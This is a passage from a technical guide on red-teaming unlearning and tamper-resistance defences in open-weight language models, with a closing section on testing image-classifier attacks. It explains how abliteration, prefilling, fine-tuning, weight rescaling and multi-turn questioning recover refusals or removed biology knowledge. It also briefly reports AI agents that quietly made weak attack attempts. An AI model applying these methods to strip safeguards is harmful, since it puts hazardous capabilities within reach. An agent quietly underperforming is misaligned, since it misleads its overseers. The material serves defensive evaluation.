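The analysis does not show that three attacks are enough, because each component is a weighted mixture of all 11 attacks and cannot be run by itself. The analysis also subtracts each attack's average, so an attack that recovered exactly 30 points from every model would add nothing to the variation, even though it might well be the most important attack in the suite.

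Rare successes also barely register. Suppose that ten attacks produce gains with a standard deviation of 15 points across 65 models, and that an eleventh recovers 40 points from one model and nothing from the rest. Ignoring the weights, the eleventh attack's share of the total variation is

$$\frac{40^2 \times (1 - 1/65)}{10 \times 65 \times 15^2 + 40^2 \times (1 - 1/65)} \approx 0.01$$

Three components could account for 89% of the variation without reflecting this attack. If a developer plans to release the one vulnerable model, the attack's success on that model matters more than the other results.

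The 65 models are also less varied than 65 separately trained models would be, because nearly all are snapshots of the same eight training runs. No analysis of these 11 attacks can reveal anything about a route that none of them used.

Another analysis by Che and colleagues supports using a variety of attacks. They used the results of three attacks to predict how well the most successful input-space attack would do on a model. The five trios that predicted this best each included at least one tampering attack. The improvement was modest, though. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

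### One method can be both the strongest and the weakest

All of these unlearning results come from a single base model, and other models might behave differently. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared 12 methods on the same Llama model, then repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer. The table shows WMDP scores for the two methods tried on Qwen.

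| Attack on Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on the removed material | 69% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning on maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of sentences | 70% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Quantization | 36% | 29% |

A red team that fine-tuned only on the removed material would have judged NPO more robust than RMU. A team that fine-tuned only on unrelated data would have found that RMU held up almost perfectly while NPO collapsed.

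The unrelated sets supplied 8,000 training examples but the removed material only 400, which makes RMU's resistance to the unrelated data more impressive. NPO had also left Qwen unable to solve any problems in a standard maths test. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks may have repaired that general damage and restored the biology capability as a result.

Quantization recovered nothing here or on WMDP with Llama, but it did recover removed material on MUSE, a benchmark that includes removing the contents of particular books. When Fan and colleagues stored the NPO model's weights in 4 bits each, its score on that material rose from 2.1 to 30.3. A red team that dropped quantization because of the WMDP results would have missed this.

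It's also unclear which routes can be tested in place of others. Fan and colleagues found that methods resistant to adversarial prompts also tended to resist fine-tuning on the removed material, but the link with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning was weaker. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, unrelated fine-tuning behaved much like the simpler prompt attacks, while fine-tuning on biology behaved differently. The two teams used different prompts and methods, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a red team should run adversarial prompts, fine-tuning on the removed material, and unrelated fine-tuning.

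### Defences tested only against fine-tuning

Some developers saw how powerful fine-tuning is and built defences specifically against it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two of these defences, TAR and SEAM. They used a version of TAR that protects the model's refusals. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities.

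Neither of their attacks involved training. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's activations linked to refusal and edits the weights to remove it. Prefilling writes the opening of the model's reply as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. The table shows how often a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers.

| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
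|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |

The combination's success rate against SEAM was higher than the sum of the two attacks' separate rates, but against TAR it did worse than abliteration alone. The suite should therefore include combinations as well as the individual attacks that make them up.

The abliteration figures favor the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of dozens of settings worked. On the 8-billion-parameter SEAM model, trying all 96 settings succeeded on 73% of requests, while one setting picked at random succeeded on 4%. But a single setting that Kuo and colleagues chose by testing it on other requests reached 58%, so an attacker wouldn't need many tries.

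*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the same gap. It tested three open models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Prefilling with malicious instructions and attacking the activations behind refusal substantially increased harmful answers on safety benchmarks. The paper recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before any release.

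Both studies concern refusal, so they don't show that removed knowledge would come back the same way. But a suite for removed capabilities could easily have the same gap. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, the attack that worked best on RMU also cancelled directions in the activations and needed no fine-tuning.

Using many attacks does not prevent this. *TamperBench* ran nine attacks on 21 open models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model, and at least one attack worked on each model. Every model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general-ability test. Yet eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth altered the numerical form of the prompt. The 28 attacks in TAR's original tests were even more alike.

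Measured against the nine routes, three of the broadest suites have clear gaps.

| Route | Che and colleagues, unlearning tests | Fan and colleagues | *TamperBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversation | No | No | No |
| Supplied documents | No | No | No |
| Activations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pruning | Yes | No | No |
| Quantization | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on related data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
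| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combinations | No | No | No |
| Coverage | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

*TamperBench* deliberately leaves out prompt-based attacks because it is a benchmark for tampering. A developer who based a suite on it would need to add them.

### Conversations

None of the three suites tried to recover removed knowledge through conversation, though researchers had shown in 2024 that this could work. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to recover biology knowledge from a model treated with RMU. They turned 43 WMDP questions into open questions and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of the questions, compared with 11.6% for the best single automated attack and 25.6% for six automated attacks combined.

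About 86% of the successful attempts took more than one turn. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, so they are less likely to have fed the model the answers. But with 43 questions, the 51.2% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Li, Han and colleagues also point out that the comparison is uneven, because people had several turns and plenty of time while every automated attack had a single turn.

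Even a simple follow-up prompt can recover some of an unlearned model's capability. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models a WMDP biology question and then asked them to reconsider. Scores for Llama models treated with gradient ascent or NPO rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The untreated model's score barely changed, so asking a model to reconsider doesn't raise scores by itself. Scores with RMU stayed at 27%, and the effect was smaller on Zephyr, where the same methods ended between 25% and 37%.

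Pan and Wang also tried telling the model when its answer was wrong and preventing it from giving that answer again. The Llama models treated with gradient ascent or NPO then reached 70% to 76%, but this hint helps a model that knows nothing. Someone who guesses among four options, and guesses again among three after a mistake, will be right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

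RMU's 54% is close to guessing. A red team that includes conversation among its attacks has to work out the chance level for each kind of feedback it gives.

### Finding attacks that add nothing

Every attack takes time that a red team could spend on another, so it helps to know which ones are redundant. The simplest way to find out is to run the whole suite on several treated models and record which attacks recover the capability from each model, using the threshold from the written claim. The red team can then look for attacks that recover the capability from a model where every other attack fails. Here is an invented example with six models, A to F.

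| Attack | Models recovered | Recovered by no other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search 1 | A | None |
| Prompt search 2 | A | None |
| Asking the model to reconsider | A, E | E |
| Fine-tuning on related data | A, B, D | D |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | B, C | None |
| Pruning | C | None |

The two prompt searches add nothing to this suite. Unrelated fine-tuning and pruning also recover only models that some other attack recovers, but if the red team dropped both, the suite would no longer recover model C. The red team should therefore remove attacks one at a time and redo the last column after each removal. It could instead start with the attack that recovers the most models and repeatedly add the attack that recovers the most new models. Either way, three attacks are enough to recover all five vulnerable models.

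The same count can be made for questions. The percentages from Li, Han and colleagues imply that their six automated attacks had 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 successes. Those 18 successes covered 11 different questions, so at least four questions must have had just one successful attack. Either of the two best attacks alone would have missed six of the 11.

Some of that benefit may have come from the extra tries. To find out, the red team can use the same budget to rerun the best attack with new random starting points and see whether that recovers as many new questions.

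Attacks that are redundant on one set of models may not be redundant on another. In *TamperBench*, a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to put helpfulness ahead of safety was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but another attack did best on the remaining seven. The models in the table should therefore come from different base models and removal methods. Che and colleagues have published 64 of their models, which gives a red team an easy place to start, though all 64 share one base model.

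An attack with no recoveries of its own may still be worth keeping if it is quick to run. Asking a model to reconsider takes seconds, and it might work against the next removal method. The case for dropping an attack is much stronger when it is slow and closely resembles another in the suite, as with the two prompt searches.

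## Running each attack hard enough

A suite can include every known type of attack and still miss a capability, because each attack's success depends on many small choices. Fine-tuning, for example, requires choosing a learning rate, a training length, an order for the examples and which software to use. An attack that fails with one set of choices may work with another, or when repeated with the same ones.

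Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they retested TAR and RepNoise, two of the defences Che and colleagues had compared. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 "adversaries" and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack each defence was meant to withstand.

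### The same attack, run five times

They first repeated three of the TAR developers' attacks using the developers' code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance events such as the order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had left the WMDP biology score near chance and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the Llama model before TAR. Results varied widely between the new runs, and the developers' figures fell within that range, so the developers had not misreported anything.

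This also affects how to interpret the TAR result in the comparison by Che and colleagues, where the strongest attack raised the model's score only to 36%. The two teams may have tested different versions of TAR, but a gap that large suggests that the earlier attacks were not tuned well enough for this model.

The original test of RepNoise had no randomness because the code presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the most successful of the five attacks made the defended model's answers almost as harmful as the undefended model's. The fixed order had hidden how much the result depended on luck, and getting the same result every time can make a test seem more reliable than one whose results vary.

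If one run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one run succeeds | Five runs all fail | Fourteen runs all fail | Runs needed to get the chance of missing below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 49% | 59 |

If an attack succeeds on 20% of runs, a red team that stops after five runs has about a one-in-three chance of missing it. An attacker can keep trying, and a single success gives them a model they can copy indefinitely.

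Running more seeds doesn't help if the settings are wrong. Suppose a team has ten combinations of settings, and one of them works 80% of the time while the other nine never work. If the team picks one combination at random and runs it with ten seeds, it has about a 10% chance of success. If it uses those ten runs to try each combination once, it has an 80% chance. So it makes sense to try many settings first, then repeat the most promising ones.

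### Small changes with large effects

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used public one and kept the main settings the same. The attacks on both defences became more successful and more consistent. The programs differed in details that few people would think to report, such as which parts of the text counted towards the loss.

Changing the learning rate schedule also turned an unreliable attack on TAR into a consistently successful one. So did using LoRA instead of updating all the weights. TAR's developers had already found the LoRA result but gave it little emphasis.

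Qi and colleagues raised the score of an earlier version of TAR on the biology questions without changing its weights. The model scored about 25% in the standard format, where only the probabilities of the answer letters count. When they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format, it often replied in sentences that didn't begin with a letter. They had people and a language model read the replies and work out which option each one meant, and the score rose above 45%. A newer version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it overreacted to harmless biology questions.

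Scoring can also make a model look less able on general tests than it is. TAR scored 18% on a general-knowledge exam in *TamperBench*, partly because 22% of its replies gave no answer letter. With a language-model grader that ignored formatting, the score rose to 24%, still well below the 40% or more that other defended versions of the model achieved.

The pattern extends beyond these two defences. A review cited in *TamperBench* found that developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside red teams found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

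### Why the attacks on TAR had failed

Qi and colleagues found that the loss shot up in the first few steps of the failed attacks because the gradients were enormous. They suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. When they made the start of training gentler, the loss fell smoothly and the biology score largely recovered every time. TAR's resistance seems to have depended on this unstable start, much as some image defences depended on giving the attacker a useless gradient.

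A red team should check the training loss of every failed fine-tuning run. If the model never got better at predicting the attack's training text, the training didn't work, and the failure is weak evidence that the capability is gone.

The original capability had also survived in the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on the text its developers had used to preserve its other knowledge. That text should not have contained the removed knowledge, yet the model recovered most of its biology score. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its answers to harmful questions. Both sets of developers had described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information.

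### Average and worst case

Many of the 28 adversaries in TAR's tests were similar. In the biology tests, 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, and the other eight used three other datasets. The developers reported the average result in their main table. Only two of the 28 adversaries used LoRA, the most effective attack, so it had little influence on the average.

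Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 26% and two raise it to 65%. The average is

$$\frac{26 \times 26 + 2 \times 65}{28} \approx 28.8\%$$

The average across attacks looks close to chance, but anyone who uses either of the two successful attacks gets the capability back. Adding more weak attacks would lower the average further without making the model any safer.

A claim that a capability is gone has to be judged by the worst result, but an average is useful for other purposes. It can help predict whether ordinary users will remove a safeguard by accident, if the attacks reflect how people normally fine-tune models. *TamperBench* reports both the worst result and the average over malicious attacks, since the average gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search.

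The worst result tends to overstate the remaining capability, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will average 25%, but the best of 40 independent attempts will typically be about 34%, or about 28% with 868 questions. To avoid this bias, a red team can choose the best settings on one set of questions and report the score on another. When it measures excess recovery, it should also run the same search on the never-taught comparator.

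*TamperBench* also shows how misleading a weak attack can be. It tuned a defence called Booster against a fine-tuning attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. Tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score after the full-strength attack was at least 0.82. A developer who had run only the weak attack could have honestly reported that Booster worked almost perfectly.

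Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make narrower claims, as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify the attacker's tools and budget, and the red team would have to search thoroughly within those limits. However, 15 minutes of protection is useful for a safe because a burglar may get caught, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for months in private.

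### A stronger case: filtered training data

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data have held up much better. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. These models resisted 10,000-step attacks that made two passes through 24,453 documents about the removed topics.

That was more fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues found in any comparable study. They ran four attacks on each model, two that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA, and plotted the average and the spread. They also tried mixing harmless text into the attack data, which didn't help the attacks. Four runs is still few given what happened to TAR, and they acknowledge that better attacks would probably recover more.

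They also found three exceptions.

| Attack | Result on the filtered models |
|---|---|
| Changing activations | Worked on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model saw each answer separately |
| Supplying documents in the prompt | Worked, unless the model had also undergone circuit breaking |
| Fine-tuning, then supplying documents | Worked on every model, including those with both defences |

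The activation attack may not have recovered any biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models a general trick for picking the right option, since it failed when the models couldn't compare the options. Another experiment supports this. They trained filtered models on biology text they had deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores often went up. False statements shouldn't teach a model true ones, so the text had probably helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

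The attacks with documents are more worrying for misuse. They are consistent with the model lacking the knowledge, because the attacker supplies it. But they show that the model can still use knowledge it is given, so a developer can't conclude from the fine-tuning results alone that the model would be no help to someone who already has the right papers.

### Later attempts to break the filtered models

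*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge so far. The team changed the filtered model's weights so that it gave all the same answers but learned faster.

A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its output depends only on their product, $ab$. One step of ordinary gradient descent changes the output by about

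$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta\,(a^2 + b^2)\,g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. If both weights are 1, then $a^2+b^2$ is 2. If they are 4 and ¼, the product is still 1, but $a^2+b^2$ is about 16. The two models give identical answers, yet the second changes eight times as much in one step.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled weights on this principle, then fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. They ran each attack with three seeds and tested the models on 100 other questions.

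| Model | Rescaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | To learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | To learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the filtered model seemed resistant only because of how its weights happened to be scaled. I think the experiment doesn't fully support this. They never rescaled the unfiltered model to learn faster, so they compared a tuned attack on one model with an untuned attack on the other. They also trained directly on WMDP questions, which can teach test-taking tricks. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test, about what the filtered model scored without rescaling. With only 100 test questions, each score also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

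The experiment shows that the number of steps a model withstands depends partly on how the attacker prepares it. It doesn't show that the filtered model had kept the knowledge, or that it would have failed the original 10,000-step test if someone had rescaled it first. The last row also shows that rescaling can make an unfiltered model look resistant without removing anything. In a much smaller text classifier that had undergone unlearning, the same kind of rescaling cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25, although this was a single run.

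Rosati and colleagues also prove that having no information about the right answer doesn't guarantee slow recovery. In their simplest example, the model multiplies its input by a single weight, and the right answer is the input itself. If the weight is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. One training step can change the weight to 1, which makes the model always right. The missing capability was easy to learn because the model already had everything else it needed.

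Filtering has been less durable in models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for about $50 per full run, though larger models required more compute. Because this attack teaches the missing material, the result shows that the material is cheap to replace but doesn't show that the models had kept it.

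*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a result that is harder to explain as new learning. It examined Evo 2, a model trained on filtered genetic sequences. A simple classifier that read Evo 2's internal activations predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as it did with a model trained without filtering. Nobody had fine-tuned Evo 2, so it had probably learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses. A language model might infer less about a removed topic from the rest of its training text, but a red team would have to test that.

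### Plotting recovery against effort

A single score at the end of an attack doesn't show how many steps the attack needed. A model that fails after 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end with the same score. The final score can also be lower than one the attacker reached earlier. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested models every 100 steps during fine-tuning and found that their performance sometimes fell and then partly recovered.

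A red team should plot the score against the attacker's effort, with one line for the treated model and another for a comparison model that was never taught the capability. It should show the best run as well as the average. It should also plot general ability, so readers can tell a resistant model from a broken one.

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's effort because steps vary in size. One step in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, while one step in Rosati and colleagues' attacks used four short questions. Token counts are easier to compare, and computing cost is better still for judging who could afford the attack.

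Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead set a target and measure the effort needed to reach it. They trained models on filtered data and periodically used gradient ascent during training to suppress medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The result is promising and much easier to interpret than a claim that the model "resisted" a certain number of steps. But the ratio depends on tuning the attack equally well for both models, since an unstable start could also make one of them learn slowly.

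The plot also helps the red team decide when to stop. The team can stop early if the treated model recovers, or if the comparator catches up with it, because from then on both models may be learning the same thing from the attack. Otherwise the team should continue until it has used the full budget stated in the written claim. A flat line isn't enough reason to stop, since a run that went wrong at the start can also produce one.

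The attack budget has to be realistic. The long attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $170 at $5 per chip-hour. If the claim covers attackers with $10,000, such an attack uses less than 2% of their budget. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for little extra money.

Good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. A second plot of recovery against the number of different documents in the attack would be useful, with enough training at each point to get the most out of those documents. If a model recovers the capability after long training on 50 documents, scarce data offers little protection.

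### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed summarise the whole curve in one number. At each point $t$ in the attack, they multiply safety, which is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, by its average score on three general tests. They then add up the results over the $T$ steps of the attack:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t) \times \mathrm{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

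This is the tamper resistance integral. The examples below divide it by $T$ to give an average between 0 and 1.

Because of the multiplication, a model can't score well just by losing all its abilities. Llama with TAR came last of 11 models, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. It got most of the biology questions wrong throughout, but its general ability had collapsed. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest at 0.358.

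The ranking depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. Suppose two hypothetical models both score 0.6 on general tests. Each starts with a safety score of 0.75, the level for guessing, which drops to 0.35 when the model fails.

| Model | Integral over 500 steps | Integral over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fails after 50 steps | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Fails after 400 steps | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Over 500 steps, the second model looks far more resistant. Over 10,000 steps, the two are almost equal, because both spend nearly all of the attack in the failed state. Dahlgren and Muhamed ran their attacks for only 500 steps, so a model that failed at step 600 would have received a perfect score. The integral works well for comparing models under the same attack, but deciding whether a capability is gone requires the curve, which shows when the capability came back and how far.

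### When AI agents tune the attacks

Until recently, staff time limited how many settings a red team could try. Someone had to start each run, look at the results and decide what to change. AI agents can now do much of this work.

Most published evidence concerns attacks through prompts and other inputs. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an effort to train an agent to attack leading models and keep revising its attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that agents can cut red-teaming from weeks to hours. It cites 2025 data on 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, in which automated methods succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People may have chosen automation for the challenges that suited it, so the gap doesn't measure how much automation helps on the same task.

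Fine-tuning should be at least as easy to automate, because each run produces a score to improve on. *TamperBench* already used an ordinary search program to choose settings. An agent could also examine a failed run, notice that the loss jumped at the start, and try a more gradual start. That diagnosis led Qi and colleagues to a reliable attack on TAR.

More runs can change the result for attacks that rarely work. If each run has a 2% chance of success, a team that makes ten runs will miss the capability 82% of the time, while an agent that makes 200 will miss it only about 2% of the time. Because agents can make so many more runs, a budget of "two weeks for three engineers" no longer describes a fixed amount of effort. It is better to state the budget as compute, number of runs and amount of data, and to name the agents the red team used. Those agents should be at least as capable as any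 an attacker could get. Since agents keep improving, the developer should date the result and repeat the test when much better ones appear.

An agent that tries hundreds of settings can find some that exploit the scoring, so the red team has to keep the final test questions away from it. An agent may also refuse to work on a dangerous capability, or make a weak attempt without saying so, as some did when Philipp asked them to invent attacks. The red team should read the agent's logs before counting its runs as failed attacks.

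## Checking an attack on a target known to be breakable

More runs and better settings make an attack stronger, but they don't show whether it is strong enough to expose a capability the model still has. One way to find out is to run the same attack on an almost identical model that is known to be breakable. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original model is very weak evidence that the capability is gone.

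In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on image classifiers known to be breakable, using a procedure they call the binarization test. It is the closest equivalent in adversarial machine learning to mutation testing.

### Planting an adversarial example

Most of the layers in an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers called features. A simple final layer, the readout, converts the features into a score for each category. The binarization test keeps the feature layers unchanged and replaces only the readout.

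The tester starts from a clean picture $x_c$ and the attacker's limit $\epsilon$. For most of the defences in the study, this limit lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The tester then draws two sets of random variations on the picture:

$$X_{\text{inner}} = \{x_c\} \cup \{N_i \text{ pictures } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x_c, \hat{x}) < \xi\epsilon\}$$

$$X_{\text{boundary}} = \{N_b \text{ pictures } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x_c, \hat{x}) = \epsilon\}$$

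Here $d$ is the distance between two pictures, and $\xi$ is a number slightly below 1 that leaves a gap between the sets. Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew 999 inner pictures and one boundary picture, with a gap of 5% of the limit.

Next, the tester trains a new binary readout $g$ to output 0 for the inner pictures and 1 for the boundary picture. The modified classifier is $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, where $f^*$ is the original feature layers. It labels the clean picture 0 and the boundary picture 1, and the boundary picture is within the attacker's limit, so at least one adversarial example certainly exists.

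```
for each clean picture x:
    inner    = x and 999 random pictures inside the limit
    boundary = 1 random picture exactly at the limit
    g        = readout trained to separate their features
    if g makes any mistake on these pictures: skip x
    h        = original feature layers followed by g
    record whether the original attack on h succeeds
    record whether 400 random tries on h succeed
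```

The guarantee holds only if $g$ separates the two sets perfectly, so the tester skips any picture where it doesn't. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few pictures, all for the same defence.

The new readout must also give scores in the same range as the old one. Defensive distillation, for instance, defeated attacks by making the scores so large that the gradient vanished. A new readout with ordinary scores would remove that obstacle, so a weak attack could pass the test but fail on the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescaled each new readout to match the original.

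In mutation testing terms, each modified classifier is a mutant, and the share that the attack beats is the mutation score. The construction avoids equivalent mutants, because the tester knows that every modified classifier has a weakness.

### Two scores

The test produces two numbers:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{pictures on which the attack succeeds}}{\text{pictures tested}} \qquad \text{R-ASR} = \frac{\text{pictures on which random tries succeed}}{\text{pictures tested}}$$

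ASR is the attack success rate, and R-ASR is that rate for an attacker who only guesses. Any adversarial example within the limit counts as a success, even if it is not the planted one.

The second score is needed because the new readout may label many pictures 1 besides the planted one. If 1% of random tries would succeed, 400 tries have a 98% chance of finding at least one adversarial example, so nearly any attack would pass the test. The chance falls to 33% if 0.1% of tries would succeed, and to 4% if 0.01% would. A high ASR is therefore good evidence of a strong attack only when the R-ASR is much lower.

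### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 pictures and the developers' own attack code. They set the pass mark at an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.95. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. They could therefore test both a flawed attack and a stronger one for every defence.

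| Attack | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' original attack | 2 | 11 |
| A stronger attack that broke the defence | 9 | 4 |

One of the two unbroken defences came from Anindya Sarkar and colleagues. Their attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified classifiers. That low rate led Zimmermann and colleagues to a mistake in the code that let some of the network's internal averages update, so the network kept changing during the attack. They froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored a perfect 1.0 on the test and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

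A reader of the original paper could hardly have noticed that mistake, so the test is clearly useful to reviewers. But because all 13 original evaluations were flawed, the study shows how often the test catches a bad attack but not how often it would reject a good one.

The stronger attacks give a rough idea of that, and four of the 13 failed the test. These four had broken their defences but were probably not the best attacks possible. Two came from the standard AutoAttack collection and weren't tailored to the defence, and the researchers behind a third attack had said it could be improved. An attack can break a defence and still fail the test, because breaking a defence takes only enough successes to bring its accuracy down, while passing the test requires finding a rare target nearly every time.

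Checking an attack on a target known to be breakable matters when the attack has failed to recover a capability from the model being evaluated. If the attack has succeeded, the red team doesn't need the check, because the recovery is enough to prove that the capability was still there.

### How two flawed evaluations passed

EMPIR's own evaluation of its defence, which combines several networks, used a sound attack wrongly. The attack moved each picture away from the category the classifier had chosen instead of the correct category, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The binarization test can't reveal this mistake, because the modified classifier always labels the clean picture correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to a bug that appears only when a programmer connects two parts that each work on their own.

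The other false pass, for a defence by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, came from a test that was too easy. Random tries succeeded on more than 75% of the pictures, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't lower that rate even by raising the number of inner pictures to 9,999. Anyone who looked at this second score would know not to trust the pass.

A strong attack should pass this check, but an attack that passes may still miss flaws unlike the planted weakness, or fail because of a mistake elsewhere in the evaluation.

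Some weaknesses exist but can't be found, so an attack should be required to find a planted weakness only if a good attack could do so with a realistic amount of effort. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could build a classifier that nobody can distinguish from a robust one, although every input has an adversarial example. It would be unfair to fail an attack for missing those examples.

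### Setting the difficulty

The tester can make the test harder by sampling more inner pictures, which trains the new readout to output 0 for more of the surrounding pictures. Moving the readout's dividing line towards the planted picture also makes the test harder, because fewer nearby pictures then count as successes. Sampling more boundary pictures makes it easier, because each one is another adversarial example for the attack to find.

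Zimmermann and colleagues tested three attacks on the same defence with the dividing line in different positions. The defence had kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' original attack, 8.16% under a better one, and 0.71% under the best. As the line moved closer to the planted picture, the random tries and the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, but the best attack still succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the score reflects an attack's strength, though it comes from a single defence.

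A test can also be too hard. If the planted example is much rarer than the defence's real weaknesses, a good attack may miss it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it fails the test. Otherwise, the tester compares its success rate with that of random tries at the same difficulty.

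A developer can cheat on this procedure, because most attacks will pass if the test is made easy enough. The only safeguard is the gap between the two scores, and Zimmermann and colleagues say only that it should be large. A tester should write down the smallest acceptable gap beforehand, for the same reason that a red team should define recovery before it attacks.

### Defences that detect attacks

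Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The tester then generates new boundary pictures until the detector accepts one, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists.

But the detector was built for the original classifier and may reject very little in the new setting, so an attack that ignored the detector could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. Attacks have to pass both tests, and an attack that ignores the detector should do badly on at least one.

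For ML-LOO, the second of the unbroken defences, the developers' attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also made the altered picture's features resemble those of an ordinary picture. It scored 0.99, and accuracy under attack fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

### Warning signs in a failed attack

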